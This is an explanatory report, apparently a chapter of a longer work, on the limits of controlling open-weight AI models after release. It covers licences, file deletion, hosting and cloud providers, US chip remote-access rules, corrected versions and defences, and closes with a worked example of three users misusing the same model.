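A licence is the developer's permission to use the weights, and it can forbid certain uses, but most open models come without such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow any use, and only 21% had a policy on prohibited uses.

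Chae and colleagues also compared the rules of the best-known model families:

| Model family | Where the developer sets its rules on use | Listed response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | In the licence | Ending the licence |
| Gemma, before Gemma 4 (Google) | In a policy that forms part of the terms of use | Restricting use |
| DeepSeek | In its own licence, which also covers military uses | Restricting use |
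| Qwen (Alibaba) | In a policy on its website, separate from the licence | Warnings, removal and other steps |

Licence terms can differ between models from the same developer. According to *RankLLM* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, DeepSeek has published some weights under its own licence and others under MIT. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibited certain uses, but *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the newest models would come under Apache 2.0. TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License* explains that the earlier licence had let Google end a user's access, and that businesses no longer need to worry about Google changing the terms. Permission under Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Google can't withdraw it from a customer who turns out to be running a fraud.

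Alibaba's policy for Qwen is hard to enforce for a similar reason. Most Qwen models also use Apache 2.0, and Chae and colleagues argue that the license's broad, unconditional rights often override a separate list of prohibited uses. Alibaba can still warn or remove users of its own service.

Even Meta's stricter licence might not hold up in court. Such licences rely mainly on copyright, which requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that people can reach through a link but never have to accept.

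There seems to be no public record of a developer ending a licence to stop a criminal. Disputes that reach the news are more often about credit. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* (2026) lists two from March 2026. Anysphere had built a feature of its coding tool Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without attribution, and the Japanese company Rakuten had deleted the licence file from a model based on DeepSeek V3. Nobody had sued Anysphere as of that month.

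Licences can influence companies like these, which have customers and a reputation to protect, but they have much less effect on people who intend harm. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* studied web applications built on models without refusals and found that they broke the licence terms of at least a quarter of the open models they used. Someone committing fraud already risks prison, so the threat of losing permission to use a model adds little deterrence.

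Occasionally a website that hosts models enforces the developer's terms. While Joe Biden was president, a co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that generated recordings of Xi Jinping singing. The co-founder said that the terms of the underlying software didn't allow political uses, and that Hugging Face prohibited impersonation without consent. However, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted similar models of Biden.

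### Deleting the files

Microsoft tried to withdraw an open model in September 2025. The model, VibeVoice-TTS, turns text into natural-sounding speech up to 90 minutes long with up to four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company published it on August 25 and announced on September 5 that it had removed the code because people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose.

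A notice on a community backup of Microsoft's VibeVoice model, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), says that Microsoft deleted the larger version from Hugging Face on September 4, along with the page that held the code. The person who made the backup had already saved the weights and a copy of the code from about two days earlier. Microsoft initially said that the page would stay disabled until it was confident that nobody could misuse the model, but deleting its own files couldn't prevent misuse of other people's copies. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, another copy, restores the deleted code and states that everything in it remains under Microsoft's MIT licence, so Microsoft probably had no legal grounds to object.

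Ten days passed between the release and the deletion. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 after three days, but the shutdown would have worked just as well after ten days or a year. Speed matters much more when withdrawing an open model, because people can only save copies while the files are available.

Deletion can work better for models that few people care about. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Most depicted women, and people had used such models to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under generic names.

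About one in ten of the models Civitai deleted had reappeared on the largest alternative site. The rest may survive on private disks or smaller sites, but they are harder to find than before. Civitai had given uploaders a short time to save their work before the deletion, which was fair to people who had made harmless models, but it also gave others time to organise an archive.

Hugging Face mostly acts on reports, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, so harmful models can stay up until someone complains. Even when Transformer sent the company links to every model in its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed only some of them.

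A site that wanted to do more could focus on the accounts that repackage modified models. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had removed models' refusals, but three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies that run easily on home computers. Acting against those three would affect far more copies than acting against the original makers. But one of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so this would also disrupt many harmless copies.

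Removing models from Hugging Face might also come too late to stop existing copies. One of the three accounts disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies of its 936 modified models still circulate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the modified models on Hugging Face had already spread to five other major platforms, which Hugging Face has no power over.

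### Companies that host open models

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can restrict its users just as a closed provider can. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what uses of Gemma 4 Google allowed through an API key. According to the reply, Google's API terms and its policy on prohibited uses apply to the hosted model, but not to weights that people download and run themselves. If Google finds someone using its hosted Gemma to write malware, it can revoke their key, but the person can then download Gemma under Apache 2.0 and continue.

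A banned user can also switch to another host. In July 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the gateway OpenRouter already offered Moonshot's Kimi K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. An abuser banned by one could try the other six, usually without paying more. To prevent this, the hosts would have to share warnings, as some closed providers do about distillation.

Moonshot has some influence over the larger hosts. K3's licence, as quoted by Willison, requires companies that sell access to the model as a service to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. The clause may be mainly about money, but Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to keep logs, respond to reports of abuse and withdraw a dangerous version. O'Brien and colleagues recommended similar terms for partners that hold a closed model's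 weights. For an open model, such terms would work better than a ban on individual misuse, because Moonshot can find out who its hosts are and a large company has a lot to lose in a lawsuit. Small hosts, which earn less than the limit, would not have to sign.

Some hosts don't want to restrict their users. 10a Labs describes one, Venice.ai, which commissioned a version of a Mistral model with most of its refusals removed and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. Such a company could still close the account of someone planning an attack, but it would be less likely to notice them, and its customers chose it partly for its lack of restrictions.

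Hosts that refuse to act still depend on other companies, such as the payment processors whose objections led Civitai to change its rules. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* mentions one application, reportedly with more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. Losing card payments would quickly hurt such a business. But payment companies are poor judges of AI safety and might cut off legal services that merely embarrass them.

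Hugging Face lets visitors try some models on its site as well as download them. According to ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Hosts AI Models Enabling Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, the research group AI Forensics wants the company to filter prompts for image models and scan the results. This could block harmful requests made on the website, but not those made to a downloaded copy of the model.

### Cloud companies and chips

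A cloud company can close the account of someone who misuses an open model on its machines, which stops that copy. But it has to find out about the abuse, and it normally has no reason to check what its customers are running. It is more likely to hear from a victim who has traced an attack to one of its IP addresses. The abuser loses whatever was on the rented machines, but can rent others elsewhere and download the public weights again.

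Governments have begun to regulate who may rent AI chips. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends the country's export limits on advanced chips to remote access. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop people from getting round those limits by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a group of countries that includes China and Russia. Data centres already serving such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

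The rule would not catch most people who misuse an open model. Its threshold equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI processors. If these are about as powerful as H100s, a Chinese company could run 11 copies of K3 in a foreign data centre and stay below the threshold. The rule depends on where a company is based, not on what it does with the chips, so it wouldn't cover a British or American criminal.

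The customer checks might help a little more, because a data centre that knows who its customers are can respond faster when a victim complains. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters should keep records of how a data centre finds out who owns its customers, and should treat missing information as a warning sign. The rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips that a data centre has already installed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes a similar requirement that exporters selling chips to those two markets explain how the buyer will keep out unauthorised remote users, such as those working on weapons.

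The government's authority to control rented computing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power fell outside its rules, and that it supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. If a court agreed that current law doesn't cover providing computing power, it could strike down the part of the rule that covers data centres' services.

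The rule will probably affect future open models more than existing ones. Morrison Foerster describes it as part of a long effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy the most advanced models. Chinese companies now publish many of the best open models, and a company with fewer chips may take longer to train its next one.

### Corrected versions, warnings and defences

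Microsoft published a more restricted speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December 2025. Microsoft (2025) says it supplied the voices in a fixed format partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and it asked anyone who needed a different voice to contact the team. Microsoft can then ask why someone wants to imitate a particular person. The restriction helps honest developers who don't want their product used for fraud, but a fraudster can keep using the September copies of the older model.

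A developer can also warn people about a danger it can't remove. A public warning helps companies prepare, but it also shows abusers which model to download, so it makes sense to warn the likely victims privately first if there are few enough of them. Warnings written for the model's users may be lost because, as Chae and colleagues point out, documentation can disappear or go out of date as people modify models and pass them on. They propose a standard safety document that would have to be updated for each new version.

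The most reliable measures protect the target and work whichever copy the abuser has. A bank that stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity is safer from every copy of VibeVoice, including copies nobody knows about. The bank has to pay for this change, and customers lose a check that some found convenient. Such measures also work only against harms for which a defence exists. Companies can install a software fix within days, but nobody can protect the public against a new biological virus that quickly.

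### Three users of the same model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a large language model, and a month later researchers discover that it is unusually good at breaking into a common brand of office router. Three people are already using it to do this, one through a hosting company's API, one on rented cloud machines, and one with a compressed version on a home computer.

The hosting company can do the most. It can add a classifier for attacks on routers, search its logs for customers who have asked about such attacks, and block the first person's account. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the host can install it for all its customers at once. The cloud company can shut down the second person's machines, but it probably needs a complaint to know which customer to look at. Stopping the copy on the home computer requires finding its owner, which is a job for the police.

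| Measure | Hosted service | Rented machines | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ends the licence | Works if the host obeys | Works only if the user obeys | Works only if the user obeys |
| Hugging Face deletes the files | The host keeps its copy | The user keeps their copy | The user keeps their copy |
| The host blocks the account | Works | No effect | No effect |
| The cloud company closes the account | Affects the user only if the host rents machines there | Works if the company finds out | No effect |
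| The developer releases a corrected version | Works if the host installs it | Works only if the user installs it | Works only if the user installs it |
| The manufacturer fixes the routers | Works once owners install the fix | Works once owners install the fix | Works once owners install the fix |

The US chip rule isn't in the table because none of the three people uses close to 750 chips on behalf of a company from a listed country. The first two people can also respond to a ban by moving to the next column. This takes some money and skill, so a few would give up, but the others could carry on because the weights are public.

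The balance between the columns depends on how much hardware the model needs. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse it, and hosts stop half of those who use their services while cloud companies stop a fifth of those who rent machines. If the model is so large that 600 people use a host, 300 rent machines and 100 run it at home, these companies stop 360 of the 1,000. If a later model can do the same on an ordinary laptop, perhaps 200 use a host, 200 rent machines and 600 run it at home. The companies then stop only 140, even though they still stop the same shares of their own customers.

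The strongest open models still need far more computing power than a laptop has, but TechWyse reports that the smallest Gemma 4 models already run on phones without an internet connection. As developers get more ability out of smaller models, abilities that now need a data centre will probably run on home computers. Hosts and cloud companies can therefore do the most soon after a dangerous ability first appears in an open model, while few people can run the model themselves. In the example, the router manufacturer should use that time to get its fix installed.
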